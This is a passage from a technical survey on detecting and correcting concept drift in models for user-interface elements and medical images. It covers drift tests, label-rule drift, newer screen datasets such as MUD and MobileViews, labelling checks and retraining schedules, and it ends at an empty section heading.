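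Long waits for labels are normal in medicine. A diagnosis may follow an X-ray by days, weeks or months, and paying experts to label images may cost too much (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*). How much the wait harms a model depends on the data. In *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of six real data streams, delayed labels made almost no difference to models on two streams with little or no detected drift. On three others, accuracy fell by an amount that depended on how much each drift changed the task, not on how many drifts there were.

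### Comparing old and new images without labels

Raw pixels differ between any two screenshots, so detectors that work without labels usually compare embeddings. A standard measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, define it for two distributions P and Q in a form equivalent to

MMD(P,Q) = sup |E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]|,

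where X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and the supremum (the largest value) is over a fixed family of smooth functions f. MMD is thus the largest difference in averages that any function in the family can produce. A kernel k, which scores how similar two embeddings are, defines the family. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the square of the MMD reduces to three averages:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

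If pairs of old screenshots have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of new ones also 0.6, and pairs with one of each 0.5, then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If old and new screenshots come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero, apart from chance differences between samples.

A permutation test estimates how large those chance differences are. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 old and 200 new chest X-rays and divided them at random into two groups 999 times. If the MMD between the old and new X-rays is larger than nearly all of the 999 MMDs between random groups, chance is unlikely to explain it.

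Wan and colleagues replace the fixed kernel with a neural network that they keep retraining as data arrive. Their detector compares each short stretch of data with the one just before it. This works for sudden drift but may miss incremental drift, since neighbouring stretches can look alike even when the design changes a lot over a year. Comparing new data with a fixed reference sample from the training period avoids that problem.

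Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. D3, the detector in Oda's table, does this with a sliding window of data and scores the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen new item a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. If the two samples have the same distribution, the AUC should be about 0.5, and D3 raises an alarm when it passes a set threshold above 0.5. Oda warns against including any feature that always increases with time, because it separates any two periods even if nothing relevant has changed. The date is one such feature, and screenshots often show it in a status bar or calendar, so operators should mask it before running the comparison.

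Operators can also compare the model's current output scores with earlier ones. If a detector used to label 30% of elements as buttons and now labels 22%, either the screens have changed or the model is missing buttons. A model produces far fewer output scores than embedding values (14 against 512 per X-ray in Kore and colleagues' study), and the scores leave out most visual changes that do not affect the model's answers.

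Any comparison of whole samples can miss a change in a small group of images. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) calls this the masking effect. If only payment screens get a new design, and they make up 2% of all screenshots, the overall distribution barely changes. The paper's remedy is to group similar items and monitor each group separately, which also shows the operator where the drift is.

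### What an alarm does and does not establish

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a single number between two samples, such as the model's highest class probability for each image. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In other words, it is the largest difference between the share of old images and the share of new images that fall below the same value. With n images on each side, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when

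D > √(−ln(0.025)/n).

The threshold is about 0.061 with 1,000 images in each set and about 0.019 with 10,000. Khan and Sadaoui's formula has 0.05 instead of 0.025, which suits a one-sided test and lowers the threshold for 1,000 images to 0.055.

Suppose that the model's highest probability is below 0.8 for 20% of the old screenshots and 23% of the new ones, and that the gap is no larger at any other threshold. D, the largest gap, is then 0.03. With 1,000 screenshots on each side, the test raises no alarm, but about 4,100 on each side would be enough to trigger one. An alarm means that a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't measure errors, so the model may still label all the affected screens correctly.

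Frequent testing produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. Testing each number in a 512-number embedding separately at the same level produces about 26 false alarms a day. Fellicious and colleagues consider the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test unsuitable for data with many features. A stricter level reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect real drift.

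Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, instead control the average time until a false alarm. Before each new image, their program chooses a score that should be higher after a drift, for example from a classifier trained on the images so far. It subtracts the average score of a set of old images from the score of the new one. The difference, r, acts as the return on a bet, and the evidence M accumulates as

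M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t),

where λ is the size of the bet. While nothing changes, the returns average about zero and M grows by about one per image. If operators set the alarm at M = 10,000, the average time until a false alarm is therefore at least about 10,000 images, however often they check. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large set of old images, but in the experiments 30 were enough.

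A drift alarm can detect a real change that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Badea and colleagues demonstrated this with two published chest X-ray models, in which the classifier layer computes its outputs z from an embedding h as z = Wh + b. Any change δ to the embedding for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs unchanged. Such changes are easy to construct because the embedding has 1,024 numbers and the layer has only 18 outputs. They made three of different sizes for each model. MMD on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the outputs correctly raised none.

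The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. Monitoring the model's embeddings triggered an alarm in 97% of the cases, and monitoring its outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both methods raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests.

Whether outputs or embeddings better indicate harm depends on how harm is measured. Shifts in the output probabilities best predicted the rise in Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, while MMD on embeddings best predicted the loss in AUC, which measures how well the model ranks images. Both X-ray models fell short of a quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, but results from two better models confirmed that embeddings can trigger alarms when the outputs have not changed.

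### Detection rates and delays on images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another with the same types of scene. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of a vision transformer from 98.8% to 91.5%. Standard statistical tests, run on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, generally detected the change more often with larger windows. The Cramér-von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov-Smirnov, had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. The detection rate counts only windows from the second collection, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

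Judging images one at a time worked much less well. Six methods had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A single unusual screenshot is therefore weak evidence of drift, even when a few dozen together would be convincing.

Such small windows were enough because the change was large and complete. Kore and colleagues needed far more images to detect subtler changes. Using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken between 2016 and 2020, they created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample with images from one group of patients. With 500 X-rays in each sample, their combined test on embeddings and outputs never reached the 10% significance level as they added more men. With 4,000, it reached the 5% level once men-only images made up 40% of the new sample. The kind of change also mattered, since adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered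 an alarm, but patients over 65 had to reach 30%.

The same data include a natural drift caused by the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The combined test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. But COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings that the AUC covered, so failing to identify it could not lower the model's score. The averages also hid larger changes in the scores for individual findings.

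Zhou and colleagues tested their betting method on streams of bird photographs in which the share of birds with yellow bills suddenly rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The fastest detector combined embeddings with yes-or-no questions that a language model proposed during monitoring, such as whether the bird has a yellow beak. For interfaces, a comparable question would be whether the buttons have borders, and the answer would be more useful to a designer than an alarm alone. But the changes in the bird tests were sudden and large, and an app redesign that reaches only a tenth of users at first would take longer to detect.

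Some image benchmarks are now so easy that they no longer separate good methods from bad ones. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026), on finding the individual images affected by drift, reports that its method essentially solves the established image streams and proposes a new stream with subtler drift. None of these studies measures detection delay on dated screenshots of real redesigns, so it remains unknown how many days a detector would need to detect drift for an interface model.

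### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators care more about how much accuracy has fallen than whether the images have changed, and they can estimate accuracy without labels from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level, so its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. For a batch with 600 screenshots at 0.95 and 400 at 0.70, the estimate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. A common variant uses old labelled images to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of those images above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If accuracy was 85%, then 85% of the old images exceed the threshold, and the share of new images that exceed it is the new accuracy estimate.

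Both estimates fail when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the earlier model that recognises buttons by their borders is calibrated and 90% accurate. After a redesign, bordered text panels make up a tenth of all elements, and the model labels every one a button with a confidence of 0.97. The estimated accuracy rises slightly to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 97% = 90.7%, but the true accuracy falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0% = 81%. The estimate rises because the new panels have the borders that the model uses to recognise buttons, so it mislabels them with high confidence.

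A second model trained to predict the first one's errors has the same difficulty, because it also learns from old examples. Badea and colleagues tried this on their X-rays, and the predictions explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. They consider this a weak test of the approach because they trained the error model on a small set of images.

With some labels, operators can check whether the model's confidence values still match its accuracy. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) does this for an image classifier with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a limit. The method needs the model's probabilities and the true outcomes but not its weights, so it also works for a model that a company rents.

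### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal a change of rule

*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that no test using only unlabelled images can detect label-rule drift if the images have the same distribution under the old and new labelling rules. If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, every such test is wrong half the time about which one applies.

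The proof is short. In both worlds the images X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from P(X), so any given collection of images is equally probable in each. A test φ turns the images into a verdict, 0 for the old rule or 1 for the new. Because its input has the same distribution in both worlds, it gives the verdict 1 with the same probability, a, in both. Its probability of error is therefore

½ P(φ = 1 | H0) + ½ P(φ = 0 | H1) = ½a + ½(1 − a) = ½.

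The result applies to embeddings, output scores and confidence estimates, because all three are calculated from the images. Neither a better backbone nor any number of extra screenshots would help. The result also explains why D3 missed every rule change in Oda's benchmark.

The proposition assumes that the images stay the same. In practice, a new rule on deceptive design may soon lead companies to change their screens, and a drift detector could then pick up the new designs. But its alarm would look the same as one caused by a harmless change of style, and it would come only after companies had reacted to the rule.

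Information about a new rule must come from outside the images. SemReWrite, a method by Lamaakal and colleagues, updates a model using the revised definition in words and a few images labelled under it. The definition describes what has changed, and the labelled images help locate the new boundary between classes.

The practical way to monitor for drift is to label a small sample of recent images at regular intervals. In the earlier example, where a rule reversed the labels of 20% of screens, accuracy fell from 90% to 74%. On 100 newly labeled images, the model would make about 26 errors instead of 10, far more than chance would explain.

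Smaller losses take more labels to detect. In the milder version of that example, where the model was right on only 60% of the affected screens, accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. Operators who draw screens at random need about 550 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If they can guess which borderline designs the rule affects and label only those, accuracy on the sample falls from 60% to 40%, and about 40 labels are enough. They still need a random sample as well, in case the rule affects designs that nobody expected.

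*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a drift detector that relies on a small labelled sample. CDSeer groups recent data into clusters, and experts label a few items from each, at most about 1% of the data. It then spreads these labels to similar items and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. A detector such as DDM monitors how often the deployed model and the inspector disagree. On internal data at the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer needed 99% fewer labels and had 57% higher precision than the best earlier method that works with partial labels.

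Disagreement with the inspector only approximates error, since the inspector can be wrong too. CDSeer also clusters images of at most 28 by 28 pixels by their raw grey values, so full screenshots would need embeddings instead. The experts also have to label by the current guidelines. If they follow last year's, their labels will match the model's outdated answers and the measured error rate will not rise.

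## Adding newer designs to the dataset

When labelled samples show that a model makes more mistakes on current designs, the most direct fix is to add pictures of those designs to its training data. The best evidence on how well this works comes from research on phone screens, because much of the work on interface models still uses a dataset from 2017, and several groups have since collected newer screens.

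### Rico, a snapshot from 2017

Rico contains more than 66,000 screens from about 9,700 Android apps. Its developers collected them in early 2017 and have not updated the dataset since, as Feng, Ma and colleagues point out in *MUD* (2024). Each screenshot comes with a view hierarchy, a record exported from the running app that lists every element on the screen with its type, position and parent element. A program can turn this record into labelled boxes, so nobody has to draw them by hand.

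Many later datasets reuse Rico's screens. *MobileViews* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Screen2Words (2021), which adds written summaries to the old screenshots, and ScreenQA (2022), which adds questions. A dataset's designs can therefore be years older than its publication date. Some recent work also still uses Rico itself. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), which describes a tool that turns written requirements into prototype screens, relies on Rico because it is large and covers a wide range of apps.

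To find out how designs had changed, Feng and colleagues drew 500 Rico screens at random and downloaded the current versions of the apps, 132 in all. Six students then searched the new versions by hand and found a counterpart for 82 of the old screens. They sorted the changes into four kinds:

- **Visual appearance:** colours, contrast and the styling of elements.
- **Visual hierarchy:** the grouping and spacing that show which elements belong together.
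- **Interaction:** the steps a task takes, such as a simpler way to pick a date.
- **Typography:** typefaces and text styles that are easier to read on a small screen.

Most of this is appearance drift, since a restyled button is still a button. A new way of picking a date may also replace one type of component with another, which changes how common each class is. Feng and colleagues don't report how many pairs showed each kind of change, or how many hardly changed. The 82 pairs also leave out apps that disappeared and screens that developers dropped, so they cannot measure how much the designs changed overall.

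Of the same 500 screens, 16% had screenshots of pages that had not finished loading. In another 21%, the view hierarchy listed elements hidden beneath others, so a detector trained on it would learn to predict buttons where the screenshot shows none. A further 2% were duplicates.

### How a language model collected newer screens

Feng and colleagues built their own dataset, MUD, between February and August 2023. They downloaded popular apps from Google Play and used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to explore them. For each screen, their program sent the model the view hierarchy and a prompt to act as an expert exploring the app as fully as possible. The model returned an action, such as a tap, a scroll or text to type, in a fixed format. The program carried out the action, waited two seconds for the next screen to load, and saved the screenshot with its view hierarchy.

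In a test on 30 apps, with 15 minutes for each, this method reached a median of 60% of an app's activities, which roughly correspond to its screens. The best existing tool reached 43%. The language model could get past forms that stopped the other tools, for example by typing a plausible email address or ticking a consent box before pressing "agree".

The exploration produced 46,000 screenshots. One filter removed duplicates by comparing the types and order of the elements in each view hierarchy. Another used an image network to check whether each listed element was visible. The filters discarded about half of the screenshots. The six students then checked the rest by hand and rejected several thousand more. The final dataset has 18,132 screens, 39% of the original number, from about 3,300 apps.

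The duplicate filter would work poorly on a dataset that spans several years because it ignores colours, fonts and spacing. It treats a screen and its restyled successor as duplicates if their elements are the same. This did little harm in MUD, which covers six months, but someone who added new screens to an old dataset and ran this filter could delete the redesigns they wanted to add. Searching for duplicates only within each period avoids this.

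### Measuring detection with IoU and average precision

Feng and colleagues used Faster R-CNN to test the value of the newer screens. This detector first proposes regions of the image that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its bounding box.

The overlap between a detected box and the true one, which mAP@50 requires to be at least half, is called intersection over union (IoU):

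IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one box.

Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 square pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. If the box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.43. In this experiment a detection counted as correct if it had the right class and an IoU above 0.5.

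Average precision (AP) summarises the results for one class. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. To compute AP, the test program sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each correct box it notes the precision so far. It then adds up these values and divides by the number of real elements. (Some software smooths the precision values first.)

Take a screen with four real buttons and a detector that draws five boxes, which are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth button, which the detector missed, contributes zero:

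AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 69%.

The mAP mentioned earlier is the mean AP over all classes. AP differs from the share of buttons found, here 75%, because it also depends on whether the detector gave higher confidence scores to its correct boxes than to its wrong ones.

### What MUD's detector experiment found

Screens from the same app look alike, so Feng and colleagues split MUD by app, with 12,471 screens for training, 2,771 for validation and 2,890 for testing. They trained one detector on the MUD training screens and another, with the same settings, on all of Rico, then tested both on the MUD test screens.

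| Element | Trained on Rico (AP, %) | Trained on MUD (AP, %) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 63.4 | 75.3 | 11.9 |
| Checkbox | 75.5 | 84.6 | 9.1 |
| Text input field | 63.5 | 75.0 | 11.5 |
| Image | 72.4 | 81.9 | 9.5 |
| Radio button | 57.2 | 68.3 | 11.1 |
| Spinner (drop-down list) | 65.3 | 79.1 | 13.8 |
| Switch | 79.3 | 91.5 | 12.2 |
| Text | 80.5 | 90.7 | 10.2 |
| Toggle button | 88.6 | 93.7 | 5.1 |
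| Mean | 71.7 | 82.2 | 10.5 |

The mean gives toggle buttons (96 examples) the same weight as text (37,946). This hardly affects the conclusion, because weighting the classes by their published counts gives a gain of 10.3 points. The gain also came even though the MUD training set has only about a fifth as many screens as Rico.

### Separating newer designs from cleaner labels

Not all 10.5 points can be credited to newer designs, because MUD's labels are also cleaner. Feng and colleagues name both as possible causes. The test labels went through the same filters and human check as MUD's training labels, so a detector trained on MUD learns which boxes that process keeps and which it removes. This raises its test score regardless of the designs' age.

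The pattern across classes suggests that labels matter a good deal. Text gained 10.2 points, almost as much as buttons, although designers have restyled buttons and switches heavily while text looks much the same even in a new typeface. A cause that affects all classes alike, such as faulty bounding boxes in Rico, would explain this more easily than a change in design, which should affect some classes more than others. The choice of apps may also matter, since MUD concentrates on popular ones.

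Training four detectors on equal numbers of screens would separate the two causes:

| Training labels | Designs from 2017 | Designs from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As exported from the apps | Rico | MUD before filtering |
| Cleaned and checked | Cleaned Rico | MUD |

The published experiment covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. If a detector trained on cleaned Rico screens scored, say, 78% on the MUD test screens, better labels would account for about 6 of the 10.5 points, and newer designs, together with the different choice of apps, for about 4. Much of the material for this test already exists in Clay, a version of Rico that other researchers cleaned using machine-learning models and human annotators. For a fair comparison, Clay's labels would have to follow the same rules as MUD's.

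An easier check would be to test the two existing detectors on Rico screens with carefully corrected labels. If the detector trained on MUD also did better on these screens, newer designs could not be the reason, because the test would contain none. The 82 matched pairs would also make a good test set if the same people labelled both halves. Each pair shows the same function of the same app before and after a redesign, so the Rico detector's drop in accuracy from the old screens to the new would mostly reflect design.

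### More screens do not always help

Gao and colleagues collected a much larger dataset, MobileViews, with over 600,000 unique screens from more than 20,000 Android apps. They ran over 200 copies of Android in parallel and gathered nearly 50,000 screens a day. The process can't yet be fully automated. In a trial with 86 popular apps, fixed rules were enough to explore 16, and rules combined with a language model were enough for 38. People had to help with the rest, for example by solving puzzles meant to block bots.

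Gao and colleagues compared the datasets by training a small vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 2.0, in two stages. The model first learned to write out a screenshot's view hierarchy, using either Rico or MobileViews. It then learned to predict whether an element responds to a tap, whether one element contains another, and what type an element is. The examples for these three tasks came from as many as 300,000 screenshots, more than Rico has, so most of the screenshots must have been newer. The scores are F1 values, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

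| First-stage training | Responds to a tap | Contains another element | Type of element |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 71.1 | 59.3 |
| Rico, 66,100 screens | 66.1 | 90.6 | 73.1 |
| MobileViews, 66,100 screens | 77.1 | 91.2 | 64.0 |
| MobileViews, 500,000 screens | 80.1 | 93.5 | 68.8 |

With equal numbers of screens, a model trained first on MobileViews scores 11 points higher on taps than one trained first on Rico. A model that skips this first stage scores slightly higher than both, so the gap comes from the harm done by training on Rico rather than any benefit from the newer screens. On element types, the Rico model scores 9 points higher, and even training on 500,000 newer screens does not close the gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be because Rico's screens are simpler and more uniform, but that does not explain why training on simple screens should help with more varied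 ones.

Newer screens can also come with less complete metadata. In MobileViews, 81% of image elements lack a text description, compared with 37% in the older Rico dataset. Anyone who uses these descriptions as training labels would have labels for a smaller share of image elements after switching to MobileViews.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find the right place to click on a screen, and trained them further on either real screens or 25,000 artificially altered ones. Neither improved their accuracy. New data is most likely to help when it contains correctly labeled designs that the model gets wrong.

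### Detectors of deceptive designs

Datasets of deceptive designs have the same problem with dates, and their labels are harder to define. Jang and colleagues, whose detector appeared in December 2025, describe their 4,066 screenshots as examples of dark patterns. But 600 of these come from government and news sites and were added largely as ordinary designs for comparison.

The detector finds interface parts but does not determine whether a design is deceptive. For the small grey cancel button beside a large bright one, it would ideally output two boxes, both labelled "button". A person or a second program would still have to compare their size and colour and decide whether the difference is misleading.

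The detector's 92.8% mAP@50 is an average over five classes. It scores 99.5% on QR codes, whose look follows a technical standard, but 88.0% on buttons and 83.8% on input fields, which designers can restyle more freely. It therefore already does worst on the elements that designers are most likely to change. Jang and colleagues don't say how they divided the images, so screens from one site may appear in both the training and the validation set. They also don't give capture dates or test the detector on screens from a later date.

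In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) label the deception itself. They merged three existing datasets, including the one from *AidUI* (2023), and added newer examples, for a total of 6,725 images from 2017 to 2024. The paper reports 10,421 deceptive instances, but that count includes 3,377 images with no deceptive design, so the actual number is 7,044.

Their tool, DPGuard, first uses an image network to detect whether a screen contains anything deceptive. If it does, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, identifies the type. The researchers improved GPT-4o's prompt over 25 rounds of automatic rewriting and testing.

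Merging the datasets required new labelling rules. Shi and colleagues dropped one category, restored another and widened five. For example, disguised ads now include advertising banners at the top or bottom of a screen, while the earlier definition covered only ads in the middle. Because of this label-rule drift, old images need new labels before being combined with newer ones, even if their designs are still current.

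Shi and colleagues divided the images at random rather than by date, so the published test cannot show how well DPGuard works on new designs. The newest examples are also mostly deceptive screens. Those from lists of popular apps and websites include 722 deceptive screens and only 2 acceptable ones, too few to measure false alarms.

Of the 3,018 acceptable mobile screens, 2,757 come from a single older dataset, UIGuard, while most mobile screens from the other sources are deceptive (1,047 of 1,308). A model could therefore use a screen's source as a shortcut. If it called every UIGuard screen acceptable and every other screen deceptive, it would be right on 72% of mobile screens, compared with 57% for always answering "acceptable". Nobody has shown that DPGuard does this, but a random split would not reveal it, because the test screens would have the same imbalance. When developers add new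 deceptive screens, they should also add acceptable screens from the same apps and dates.

Another reason for caution about DPGuard's overall scores is that the test of the whole tool apparently included images used to train its first stage. The published counts for that test include all 3,018 acceptable mobile screens in the dataset. The first stage has an F1 of 0.88 for acceptable screens on held-back images, while the figure for acceptable mobile screens in the test of the whole tool is 0.98.

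Shi and colleagues ran DPGuard on 12,301 new screenshots and report deceptive designs in 25.7% of apps and 49.0% of websites. These figures are based on the tool's own decisions. On the held-back images, the first stage wrongly flagged 13% of acceptable screens. If it did the same on the new screenshots, it would pass many acceptable ones to GPT-4o, and the final percentages would depend on how many of those GPT-4o ruled out. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the new screenshots would give a direct estimate of the tool's errors on current designs.

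### Collecting the same sites every month

*ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2025) shows a better way to collect dated designs. Its program visited 2,400 websites once a month for nine months to record their cookie banners, making 21,600 visits in total. For each visit, the program used a new browser profile, the same window size and an internet address from a fixed region, and it waited up to ten seconds for a banner to appear. It saved the page's code and screenshots with a time stamp and a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that is the same for identical files.

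Because the sites and settings stay the same, a difference between two months' screenshots is more likely to come from a redesign than from a different choice of sites. The hashes also reduce the labelling work, because a banner whose file is identical to last month's can keep its old label, provided the labelling rules have not changed. Exact hashes don't match if even a date or an advertisement differs. Gao and colleagues used perceptual hashes, which tolerate small differences but may also match despite a subtle restyling.

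ConsentDiff is more useful as a method of collecting data than as evidence about trends. Guo marks the sentence that summarizes the trends "(hyp.)", apparently for hypothetical. A classifier trained on labels from simple rules assigned the banner types. It reached an average F1 of 0.84 on 240 test samples, and it classified between 28% and 41% of the banners of each type as a different type a month later.

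Classification errors could produce much of that movement. If the classifier were 84% accurate and its errors were independent from month to month, an unchanged banner would get a different label the next month about 29% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the classifier should label identical banners the same way.

The 240 test samples are also too few to measure accuracy for each month separately. Spread evenly over nine months, they would give about 27 a month, and an accuracy estimate of 84% would have a margin of error of 14 points. About 200 labelled banners a month would reduce the margin to 5 points.

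### Dating and splitting the images

A capture date alone does not show how old a design is. *PhoneWatchUI* (Wei and Maalej, 2026) is one of the newest interface datasets, with 966,186 images of phone and smartwatch apps collected from the Apple and Google stores in October 2026. Yet 35% of the Apple apps and 40% of the Google apps were last updated before 2026, so some of the designs are years old. The dataset records each app's update date, which gives a latest possible date for most of its designs. The images are advertising material without element labels, so they would need cropping and labelling before they could be used to train a detector.

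An app's version number is often more informative than the date. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test for GUI agents, lists the exact version of all 80 of its apps. Two months later, its developers repeated the test with the latest versions and found that scores changed by no more than 5%. *ScreenProof* (2026) sorts phone makers' screenshots by the version of each company's design language, the style rules that its screens share. It groups screenshots with no version listed at the source separately, which is safer than guessing the version.

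Dates and app names together make it possible to separate the effect of time from the effect of unfamiliar apps:

| | Screens from the training period | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Apps in the training data | Familiar apps and designs | Redesigns of familiar apps |
| Apps not in the training data | Unfamiliar apps, familiar period | Unfamiliar apps and newer designs |

For a detector trained on MUD, MUD's test set measures how well it handles other apps from 2023. It doesn't measure performance on designs from 2024 onwards. The difference between that score and the detector's score on later screens from apps outside the training set measures the loss over time, provided the two groups of apps are similar. For a company whose model always works with the same apps, the most important test uses later screens from the training apps. Unchanged screens can inflate that score, but removing later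 screens that are identical to training screens leaves the real redesigns.

Exact copies also occur across apps. In the Google part of PhoneWatchUI, 59% of the image positions contain a file that appears at least twice, often because publishers reuse templates. Wei and Maalej advise keeping identical files together when splitting the data.

Each period should have its own test set that is never used for training. Old test sets remain useful because they show whether an updated model still handles designs that some users have not yet replaced. *TargetFinder* (2026) describes a detector for desktop software that was trained on modern screens and also tested on older interfaces, because its developers expected test images from their own collection to give overly optimistic results. A test on older designs cannot replace one on later designs, which requires continued data collection.

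### Choosing which new images to label

Collecting screenshots is now easy, so labelling limits how many new designs a team can add. Labelling a random sample wastes much of the effort on designs that the model already handles. Suppose a team has 10,000 new screenshots, can label only 1,000, and only 2% show a new payment page. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of these pages.

The team could instead group the screenshots by their embeddings and label the same number from each group, much as CDSeer chooses items for its drift check. With 20 groups, each would get 50 labels. If the payment pages form their own group, the team has 50 examples of them instead of 20. Grouping will not separate them from other pages if the old backbone gives both nearly the same embeddings.

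Another option is to label the images on which the model is least confident, but this misses designs that it gets wrong with high confidence, such as the bordered text panels that the earlier model misclassified as buttons. Hash comparisons and version numbers help here because they identify changed screens regardless of the model's predictions.

A sensible plan is to combine these methods to choose the training images and draw a separate random sample for the test set. The selected images over-represent rare and difficult designs, so accuracy on them would be a poor estimate of accuracy in use. How many older images to keep alongside the new ones depends on how the team retrains the model.

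### Checking machine-made labels

Current vision-language models can draft labels, but people still have to correct them. In *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) had six people with interface-design experience label 27,367 elements on 1,000 iPhone screens, using 36 classes. They then gave five models the same screens, written instructions and one worked example. They counted a box as correct if it had the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

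| Model | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 65 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 53 | 58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42 | 41 | 42 |

An average screen has about 27 elements. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would draw about 32 boxes, 21 correct and 11 wrong, and miss 7 elements. Some of the wrong boxes are probably misplaced boxes for the missed elements, so an annotator would make between 11 and 18 corrections instead of drawing 27 boxes. That saves work, but the uncorrected labels would be much worse than Rico's in some respects. The models most often missed icons and other small elements. Newer models may do better.

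When the outdated model drafts labels for new screens, its mistakes can carry over into the training data. The hypothetical detector from the first section finds only 60% of flat buttons, so 40% would have no box in its drafts, and annotators notice a missing box less easily than a wrong one. Any button they overlook trains the next model to treat flat buttons as background. To estimate how many they miss, a few people can label a random sample of screens without seeing the drafts, then compare their labels with the corrected drafts.

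Human labels also need a second check. In MUIAnno, reviewers corrected about 14% of the first annotations, even though all the annotators worked from a detailed guide. Reviewing old and new screens with the same guide also prevents the problem in the MUD experiment, where a difference in labelling looks like a difference in design.

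## When to retrain, and on which data

Once a team has labelled images of newer designs, it can retrain on a fixed schedule, after a drift alarm, after a measured fall in accuracy, or when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. It can train on a sliding window of recent images or on the full history, starting from random weights or from the old model's weights. Most experiments vary the timing, the data or the starting weights and hold the other two fixed, so their results may not carry over to other combinations.

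### A schedule that balances two costs

Suppose each retraining costs C dollars, including labels, computing and checks. Drift causes no extra errors on the day of the retraining, but the daily cost of errors then grows by k dollars every day. If the team retrains every T days, the errors between two retrainings cost kT²/2 in total, or kT/2 a day. The average daily cost is

C/T + kT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + k/2, equals zero, which gives

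T = √(2C/k).

With C = 2,000 dollars and k = 10 dollars, T is √400 = 20 days. Retraining and errors then each cost 100 dollars a day, for a total of 200. The exact interval matters little, because retraining every 10 or 40 days would raise the total only to 250 dollars a day. A team that misjudges k by a factor of four therefore pays only a quarter more.

The formula assumes that errors grow at a constant rate, that each retraining removes the whole loss, and that labels are available immediately. If each retraining removed only half of the accumulated loss, the best retraining interval would fall to about 12 days and the cost would rise to about 346 dollars a day. If labels took 14 days to arrive, even a fresh model would be 14 days out of date, which would add 14 × 10 = 140 dollars a day at any interval. Faster labelling would then save more than any change to the schedule.

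Sudden redesigns break the assumption that errors grow steadily. Suppose an app update suddenly adds errors that cost 300 dollars a day. On a 20-day schedule, the next retraining is 10 days away on average, so the errors would cost an average of 3,000 dollars before then. If an alarm let the team retrain after three days, the errors would cost 900 dollars. In theory, then, scheduled retraining suits steady drift, while alarms are better for rare, large changes.

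### Schedules and alarms in experiments

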